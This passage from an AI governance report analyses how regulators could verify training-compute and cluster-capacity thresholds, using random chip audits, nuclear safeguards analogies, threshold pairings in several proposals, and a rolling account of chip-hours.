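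*SciCheck* considers a forger who overstates how much training it did, whereas a developer trying to stay below a legal threshold would understate it. Re-running stretches of the training can expose both, but an understatement may be concentrated in a single stretch. The network with the worst result had 83 stretches. If the developer had hidden all its extra training in one of them, re-running ten at random would have found it only 12% of the time. A log of chip-hours would help, because a stretch that used far more chip-hours than its declared steps required would stand out.

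Re-running also tests only the steps that lead to the final model. It doesn't reveal computation used to write training text or generate attempts that the developer discarded, which can count towards the European total. Most of the chips in Beam's reinforcement learning were generating attempts, so an inspector checking a model like that would need to know what every chip was doing, including those that weren't changing parameters.

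### What exists and what is only proposed

The tools for measuring capacity are mostly in use already, while those for proving a total mostly aren't. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, including these:

| Mechanism | What it helps to establish | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Presence of a large cluster, and a rough ceiling on past use | Usable now for coarse detection |
| Cloud billing records | Each customer's chip-hours with one provider | Usable now |
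| Site inspections | Number and type of chips, and records kept on site | Usable now |
| Register of chips from factory to scrapping | Who holds how many chips | Needs engineering work |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Whether chips are where the owner says | Needs engineering work |
| Saved snapshots and re-running | The total behind a declared model | Needs research |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | The total performed by each chip | Needs research |

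The H100 already has counters that can track operations on the chip itself, but NVIDIA designed them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. Proposals for more secure alternatives range from thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip, occupying less than 1% of its area, to a separate processor in a sealed case that checks everything going in and out. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had the feature. If work had begun in April 2026, enough chips would have it between late 2031 and 2034.

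O'Gara and colleagues list other problems, including how to resist tampering by governments, protect trade secrets, and handle the many ways developers connect their chips. A secure counter also wouldn't produce a legal total by itself. It would add up the operations of one chip, but the legal total covers one model, and a chip may work on dozens of models in a year.

Shavit's system is also a design with open problems, and *SciCheck* tests only one component. An inspector visiting a frontier developer today could count the chips quickly but would depend mainly on the developer's own records for the total training compute.

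### Checking one random chip a day

Records of declared runs don't reveal undeclared ones, so Shavit proposes inspecting randomly chosen chips. This method is good at detecting slow runs.

Suppose a country has a million H100s, all on a list. Each day inspectors choose one at random and find out what it did that day. At 40% utilisation an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, so an undeclared run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million H100-days. The table compares a fast and a slow version of this run.

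| | 100-day run | 1,000-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| Chance that a day's check finds the run | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| Chance that inspectors find it before it ends | 95% | 95% |
| Average wait if the run had no end date | 34 days | 342 days |
| Operations performed during that wait | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

The chance of detection is the same because slowing the run down gives the inspectors more days to find it. Let n be the number of chips in the run, N the number on the list and T the length of the run in days. Each daily check misses with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance that every check misses is

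(1 − n/N)^T ≈ e^(−nT/N)

Only the product nT, the number of chip-days, matters. For a given chip and utilisation, it depends on the total number of operations, not on how fast the cluster performs them. Here nT/N is about 2.9, and e^(−2.9) is about 5%. Shavit similarly found that, in the full design, spreading a run over more time on fewer chips barely lowers the chance of detection.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the general formula for such audits. If an auditor selects each item with probability p, the chance of selecting at least one of k bad items is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10%, that chance is over 99% for fifty bad items but only 10% for one. Random audits are therefore much better at catching widespread cheating than isolated cases. A slow run counts as widespread even though it occupies few chips, because the inspectors are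 sampling chip-days, and 2.9 million of those are bad.

The slow run does have one advantage, which is that inspectors have to keep checking for nearly three years instead of a little over three months. The 95% also depends on several assumptions:

- Every chip is on the list. If the whole run takes place on undeclared chips, the inspectors never find it, however many checks they make. If half of it does, their chance falls to 77%.
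- The draw is random, and the owner can't predict it or change the chip's records afterwards.
- A check recognises the run. Selecting a chip isn't the same as understanding what it was doing, and an undeclared run may resemble a small job that the owner is allowed to do. If a check recognises the run only half the time, the chance is again 77%.
- The chips and the arithmetic are those in the example. With 8-bit training the same total takes half as many chip-days, and the chance falls to 77%. If the list consisted of a million chips like Beam's, which are faster, it would be 72% at 16 bits.
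- The total is 10^26. For a run of 10^25 the chance is only 25%, and inspectors would need ten checks a day to restore it to 95%.

The example also assumes that a check reveals only one day's use. If chips kept their logs for years, inspectors could still find the fast run after it had ended, though that may be too late to stop it. With 1,000 daily checks in all, they would almost certainly find it, and their chance of finding the slow run would still be about 95%.

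The assumption that the list is complete is by far the hardest to meet. A register based on the order's threshold would omit both runs in the table, so the list has to cover individual chips, including those in small clusters. If all 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count were as fast as an H100, only about 21 checks a day worldwide would give a 95% chance of finding a 10^26 run. But the list would also have to include the 4.5 million chips that Epoch couldn't trace to a company.

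### Abrupt and protracted diversion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, distinguished between fast and slow evasion in its 2001 glossary. Both definitions use a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. In an abrupt diversion, a country removes that much in less than one material balance period, the interval over which inspectors reconcile the stock with the records. In a protracted diversion, it removes the same amount gradually over the period.

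The IAEA's inspection goal has a quantity component and a timeliness component. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), the quantity component covers the inspections needed to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over the balance period, usually a year. The timeliness component covers the more frequent inspections needed to conclude that no abrupt diversion has happened. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's glossary, under which the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into bomb components. The 2001 glossary lists conversion times of 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

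Much of this also applies to computation. A legal threshold such as 10^26 operations corresponds to the significant quantity, a run on a very large cluster resembles an abrupt diversion, and a slow run resembles a protracted one. The random checks in the example meet a quantity goal equally well for both kinds of run. Timeliness depends on cluster capacity, because inspectors who want to intervene before a run ends must visit a large cluster much more often than a small one.

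The nuclear comparison is weaker for accounting. An inspector can detect missing plutonium by weighing the stock again and comparing it with the records, but an undeclared training run leaves every chip in place. Such a run is closer to what the IAEA calls misuse, such as putting undeclared uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium. Even then, the plutonium is a physical object, whereas a trained model is a file that its owner can copy in any number. A model may also be usable as soon as training ends, while low-enriched uranium takes months to convert into weapons material, so outsiders have to detect an undeclared run while it is under way.

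The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but the computation needed for a given AI ability falls every year as methods improve. A legal limit on cumulative training computation also applies to a running total that doesn't restart each year. If a developer used 4 × 10^25 operations on the same model in each of three successive years, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, above a 10^26 threshold that no single year reached. An annual audit would catch this only if inspectors carried each model's total forward.

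The IAEA also learned not to rely on declared stocks in the 1990s, when inspectors discovered nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations in some countries that had accepted comprehensive inspections. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, the agency then strengthened its methods to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement giving inspectors wider powers. It still offers "credible" rather than absolute assurance. For chips, checking completeness would mean searching for undeclared clusters, which becomes very difficult below about 10 megawatts.

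## Setting the two thresholds together

A cluster's capacity is easier to check than the total compute used to train a model, so a rule with both thresholds can use the capacity threshold to support the training-compute threshold. Whether it does depends on the ratio between them. Dividing the training-compute threshold by the capacity threshold gives the implied time, the shortest time in which a cluster at the capacity limit could reach the total. Executive Order 14110 paired 10^26 operations with 10^20 operations per second, which gives a million seconds, or about 12 days, at full utilisation. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 29 days.

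### The pairs in four texts

Three proposals for much stricter control also set both thresholds: the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the thresholds from *A Narrow Path*.

| Pair | Total, in operations | Capacity, in operations per second | Implied time at full utilisation | At 40% |
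|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^20 | 12 days | 29 days |
| Aguirre, prohibition | 10^27 | 10^20 | 116 days | 289 days |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10^25 | 10^18 | 116 days | 289 days |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibition | 10^27 | 10^19 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, licensing | 10^25 | 10^17 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Scher and colleagues, prohibition | 10^24 | 16 H100-equivalents | 2 years | 5 years |
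| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents | 7.3 days | 18 days |

The rows aren't all comparable, because some of the speed limits apply to running a model rather than training one. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 is the clearest case. It applies to the computation behind each output divided by the time between outputs, which for one model running steadily is roughly the speed of its cluster. A developer could still train on a much larger cluster, so the 116 days in the table is not a minimum training time. If one job used all of Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's data, it would reach 10^27 operations in about 20 days at 40% utilisation.

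Aguirre wants a cap on total training compute to keep AI from becoming too powerful and a cap on computing speed to keep it from operating too quickly. He set the training cap at 10^27 FLOP because no model had been trained with that much compute when he wrote, and he expects regulators to adjust it.

His lower two thresholds match each other more closely. Developers would report the computation used to train and run any model above 10^25 operations or 10^18 operations per second. Aguirre notes that about 1,000 H100s running a model would reach that speed, and that the same cluster would need several months to reach the training figure. (He also equates the speed with about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. At 16 bits they would reach less than a quarter of it, so he was presumably thinking of much lower precision.) Elsewhere, the plan applies the threshold of 10^18 operations per second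 to a cluster's capacity. Any fast-networked cluster that could reach that speed would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on the cluster's use and requests for more computation.

Miotti and colleagues' numbers give the longest implied time, 3.2 years. Aguirre describes their plan as channelling all frontier development through a single international body, and low capacity limits would suit that aim because anyone else could make little progress. But *How to Catch a GPU* lists their speed limits under the same heading as Aguirre's limit on running models, so they may not apply to training clusters. If they don't, 3.2 years isn't a minimum training time, just as Aguirre's 116 days isn't.

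Scher and colleagues clearly limit hardware, whatever it is used for. They also specify how to account for precision, which the American rules left open. Their measure of capacity multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so an H100 counts the same at 8 bits as at 16. Their training-compute total counts every 8-bit operation in full, so their figure of two years, which assumes 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, matches the figure in the table for 16-bit training at 100%.

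The limit was set at 16 chips partly because a prohibited training run on that many would take a long time. Few individuals own that much hardware, and a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the same team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the totals. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model, and the team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It therefore set the prohibition threshold below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025, at a level that costs around a million dollars to reach. It also allowed for better methods in the one or two years before such an agreement could take effect. The monitoring threshold is meant to be high enough that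 hobbyists don't cross it by accident.

The two years apply only to a model trained from scratch. For existing models, the draft prohibits further training that uses more than 10^23 operations, which 16 H100s would reach in 73 days on the same assumptions. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many of them were free to download. Someone could break the agreement in about 73 days by training one of these further, if their cluster had enough memory.

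### What a short or a long implied time achieves

When the implied time is 12 days, a capacity threshold does little to reinforce the cumulative threshold, because clusters well below the capacity limit can still reach the cumulative one in a run of ordinary length. The order's capacity figure could identify places where a run might finish within weeks, before a quarterly report on it was due. That information is useful, but a government can get it without making the two thresholds match.

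If a cluster at the capacity limit would need years to reach the training-compute total, clusters below the limit can't realistically reach it. The total then matters mainly in facilities that inspectors already supervise. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while the chips outside supervised facilities would be too few to train anything prohibited in a reasonable time.

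The effectiveness of a capacity limit also depends on which cumulative threshold it is paired with. A cluster just below Aguirre's 10^18 limit could pass his reporting level within months, but would need 32 years at full utilisation to reach his prohibited level. Scher and colleagues use one capacity limit for both of their levels, so it makes the prohibited level hard to reach with a cluster below the limit but does very little to keep such a cluster from reaching the monitoring level.

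Neither proposal's figures prevent a breakout, in which a government or company openly abandons the rules and tries to finish before anyone can stop it. The speed of a breakout depends on the largest cluster the rules allow, not the smallest one inspectors monitor. Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 operations in about half an hour at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving large clusters in place may make breakout times too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing models. The draft relies instead on gathering the chips into known sites, where other countries could watch and, if necessary, disable them.

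A ban on large clusters would directly slow a breakout. If Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 operations per second applied to training hardware, one cluster at the limit, running at 40% utilization, would take 7.9 years to reach 10^27 operations. A country could still shorten this to less than five months by combining twenty such clusters.

### Lowering both numbers together

At 40% utilisation, a cluster of about 8,000 H100s takes a year to perform 10^26 operations. A capacity threshold set at that size therefore covers any cluster that could reach a cumulative threshold of 10^26 operations within a year. If training methods then become three times as efficient each year, both thresholds have to fall by a factor of three each year to keep covering models of the same ability.

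| Years from now | Total, in operations | Capacity limit, in operations per second | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 7.9 × 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 2,670 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^17 | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 300 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^16 | 33 |

The numbers in the last column shrink further as chips get faster. If each year's chips are 1.35 times as fast as the previous year's, the limit after five years is about seven of the chips then on sale, fewer than an ordinary eight-chip server holds.

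If only the training-compute total were lowered, then after three years a cluster at the original limit of 8,000 H100s would reach the new total in about two weeks instead of a year. The European Commission can lower its total without a new law, but it has no capacity threshold to lower with it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the director of the agreement's technical body could change both thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could block approval.

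Thresholds that are revised slowly have to start lower. If officials review the numbers every two years and methods improve threefold annually, a run at the threshold at the end of that period achieves what would have taken nine times the computation at the start. To keep the limit effective for the whole period, the law would have to start at a ninth of the intended level, with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and 890 H100s. It would also need a rule for runs already under way, since a year-long run could start within the limit and finish above it without any change of plan.

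### How many facilities a lower limit covers

There appears to be no published count of AI clusters by size. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of the number of data centres of all kinds, by power. Dividing Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million AI chips by the number of chips at each limit gives a rough maximum for the number of clusters that could reach that limit, if every chip were as fast as an H100.

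| Capacity limit | H100s | Approximate power | Data centres above that power, worldwide | Ceiling on AI clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 101,000 | 100 megawatts | no estimate | 200 |
| 10^19 | 10,100 | 10 megawatts | 335–1,325 | 2,000 |
| 10^18 | 1,010 | 1 megawatt | no separate estimate, at most 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 10^17 | 101 | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000–30,000 | 200,000 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 16 kilowatts | no estimate | 1.3 million |

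Both columns are poor guides to the true number. Many data centres contain few AI chips, and the 2023 estimate probably missed many data centres that are in China or that companies run for themselves. The ceiling assumes that every owner has exactly as many chips as the limit allows, but the largest sites have over a million. At a limit of 10^20, the ceiling is 200, and at least nine sites are known. Still, a limit of 10^19 would probably cover hundreds of facilities, and a limit of 10^17 would probably cover thousands.

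The Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to cover up to 15 companies and take each about 330 hours per year. If 1,325 owners each spent that long, the total would be about 440,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 240 people, though smaller owners would presumably have less to report. Remote permission or inspection would be far more burdensome than filling in a form.

Many of the added facilities would not be used to train frontier models. A company that uses 1,000 H100s to answer customers' questions would be at about Aguirre's threshold for remote permission. Scientific supercomputers would also exceed the lower limits. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has about 37,600 graphics chips with a combined peak of roughly 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits. That is about a seventh of the order's threshold, but more than Miotti and colleagues' strict limit.

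Scher and colleagues say that their definition covers "every supercomputer" and also three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, which a university department might own. These owners could keep operating, but a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. The draft also asks governments to avoid keeping AI chips beside other computer hardware, because mixed sites are harder to inspect. Supercomputers mix the two by design, and Scher and colleagues concede that separating them might cause more trouble than monitoring them together. Their technical body could exempt some training, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars, from the limits on total training compute.

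### An account of computing time

A third threshold would apply to the total computing time an owner or customer used over a moving period, such as the previous 12 months. The natural unit is the H100-hour, with faster chips counting for more. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, so the threshold could be 70 million H100-hours in any 12 months. An owner would reach it by using 8,000 H100s all year or 101,000 for a month.

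The table compares the three forms. In every case but the last, each cluster is below the capacity threshold.

| Case | Capacity of 10^20 | Total of 10^26 for one model | 70 million H100-hours in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 1.2 × 10^26 on 10,100 H100s, in 348 days | missed | caught | caught |
| The same run across one owner's three clusters of 40,000 H100s | missed | caught | caught |
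| Ten models of 2 × 10^25 each, in one year | missed | missed | caught |
| A teacher of 9 × 10^25 and its student of 3 × 10^25, in one year | missed | missed if the law leaves out the teacher | caught |
| One model that receives 4 × 10^25 in each of three years | missed | caught | missed |
| A new cluster of 105,000 H100s on its first day | caught | missed | missed |

The account's main advantage is that nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model. It includes the chip-hours used for discarded training text, failed runs and experiments. For the same reason, it would include the chip-hours of a company that trained nothing and used 8,000 H100s to serve customers all year. If a company crossed the limit, a regulator would have grounds to ask what the chips were doing, but that alone would not be evidence of a large model.

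The budget has to cover a rolling period, because a developer can split a training run across a fixed reset date. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes something close to an account, a cap on the operations an actor may use in a period, with a budget that could reset at regular intervals. Suppose the budget is 70 million H100-hours and resets each January. A developer who uses 40,000 H100s from the start of November to the end of February uses about 59 million hours in the old year and 57 million in the new one. Neither total exceeds the budget, but together they are enough for 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If the budget applied to a rolling 12-month period, the developer would exceed it in January.

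A longer period would cover slower training runs, but also more owners. The same limit over three years would cover the model trained in yearly instalments, as well as anyone who kept 2,670 H100s running throughout.

That paper examines how many past improvements in training methods researchers could still have discovered under various caps, whereas a regulator is trying to find large runs. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Researchers could use their budget more efficiently or, if the cap were on hardware, run the hardware for longer.

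Other proposals contain parts of an account, but none combines an owner's own chips with rented ones in a single moving total. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests reporting on data-centre usage as a next step in domestic regulation. Aguirre would have the custodians of large clusters report all computation performed on their hardware, and describes chips that stop after a licensed amount of work until someone renews the licence. Egan and Heim's running totals for cloud customers come closest but cover only rented chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold applies the same principle to money over a calendar year.

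Such a total would need one agency to receive the records and a rule about who counts as one user. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) defines a developer as the entity creating a model, including several legal entities in formal partnership, so that partners can't split a project to escape the count. It leaves crowdsourced training to later standards. Cloud companies already bill by the hour, but a company that uses its own chips has no such bills. The law could presume that every installed chip runs all the time unless the owner proves otherwise. This would require no meters and would give owners who wanted a lower figure a reason to keep good records.

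### Arguments over low capacity limits

Supporters of a low limit argue that a high one misses slow and divided training runs, and that we don't know where danger begins. They also think the burden would be narrower than it sounds. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a phone or laptop can't contain one. Combining hundreds of ordinary chips is inefficient, and the largest decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1% of the frontier's scale. Aguirre adds that a few manufacturers could do most of the enforcement, and that a governor would need data about a cluster's use but no access to the models or their training data.

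This is convincing about consumers today, but less so about those in ten years. Aguirre warns that as hardware improves, his limits would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips. Scher and colleagues expect that without limits on research, ordinary computers would in time become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. They see this as a reason to restrict research, but a reader who finds research bans unacceptable could see it as a reason not to rely on low capacity limits for long.

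The other main objection is that these controls are intrusive. Aguirre grants that national control over computing would look a lot like nationalisation, and that whoever ran an international system would hold great power over a resource everyone needs. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but they consider it a far greater danger that superintelligence built by a private company could leave one to ten people in control. This reply is convincing only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely soon, and it gives little support to a low limit in an ordinary reporting law.

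The difficulty of detecting violations is an argument against low limits, however serious one thinks the danger is. As the limit falls, more people can break the rule and enforcement costs rise. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if inspectors can't find hidden facilities, they monitor only the computing power that owners choose to show them. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, though a two-year training run on one might still be discovered.

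Arms control offers a precedent for regulating only what can be detected. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues mention the treaty when they consider phasing in their own limit, with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They worry that the delay would give governments time to hide chips.

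For a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the one-year cluster limit of 8,000 H100s is close to the 10,000 that satellites can reliably detect. A law with these two thresholds could therefore rely partly on satellite checks at first. After one year of threefold progress, the matching cluster limit would be 2,670 H100s, and finding an undeclared cluster of that size would depend mainly on sales records, chip registers and informants.
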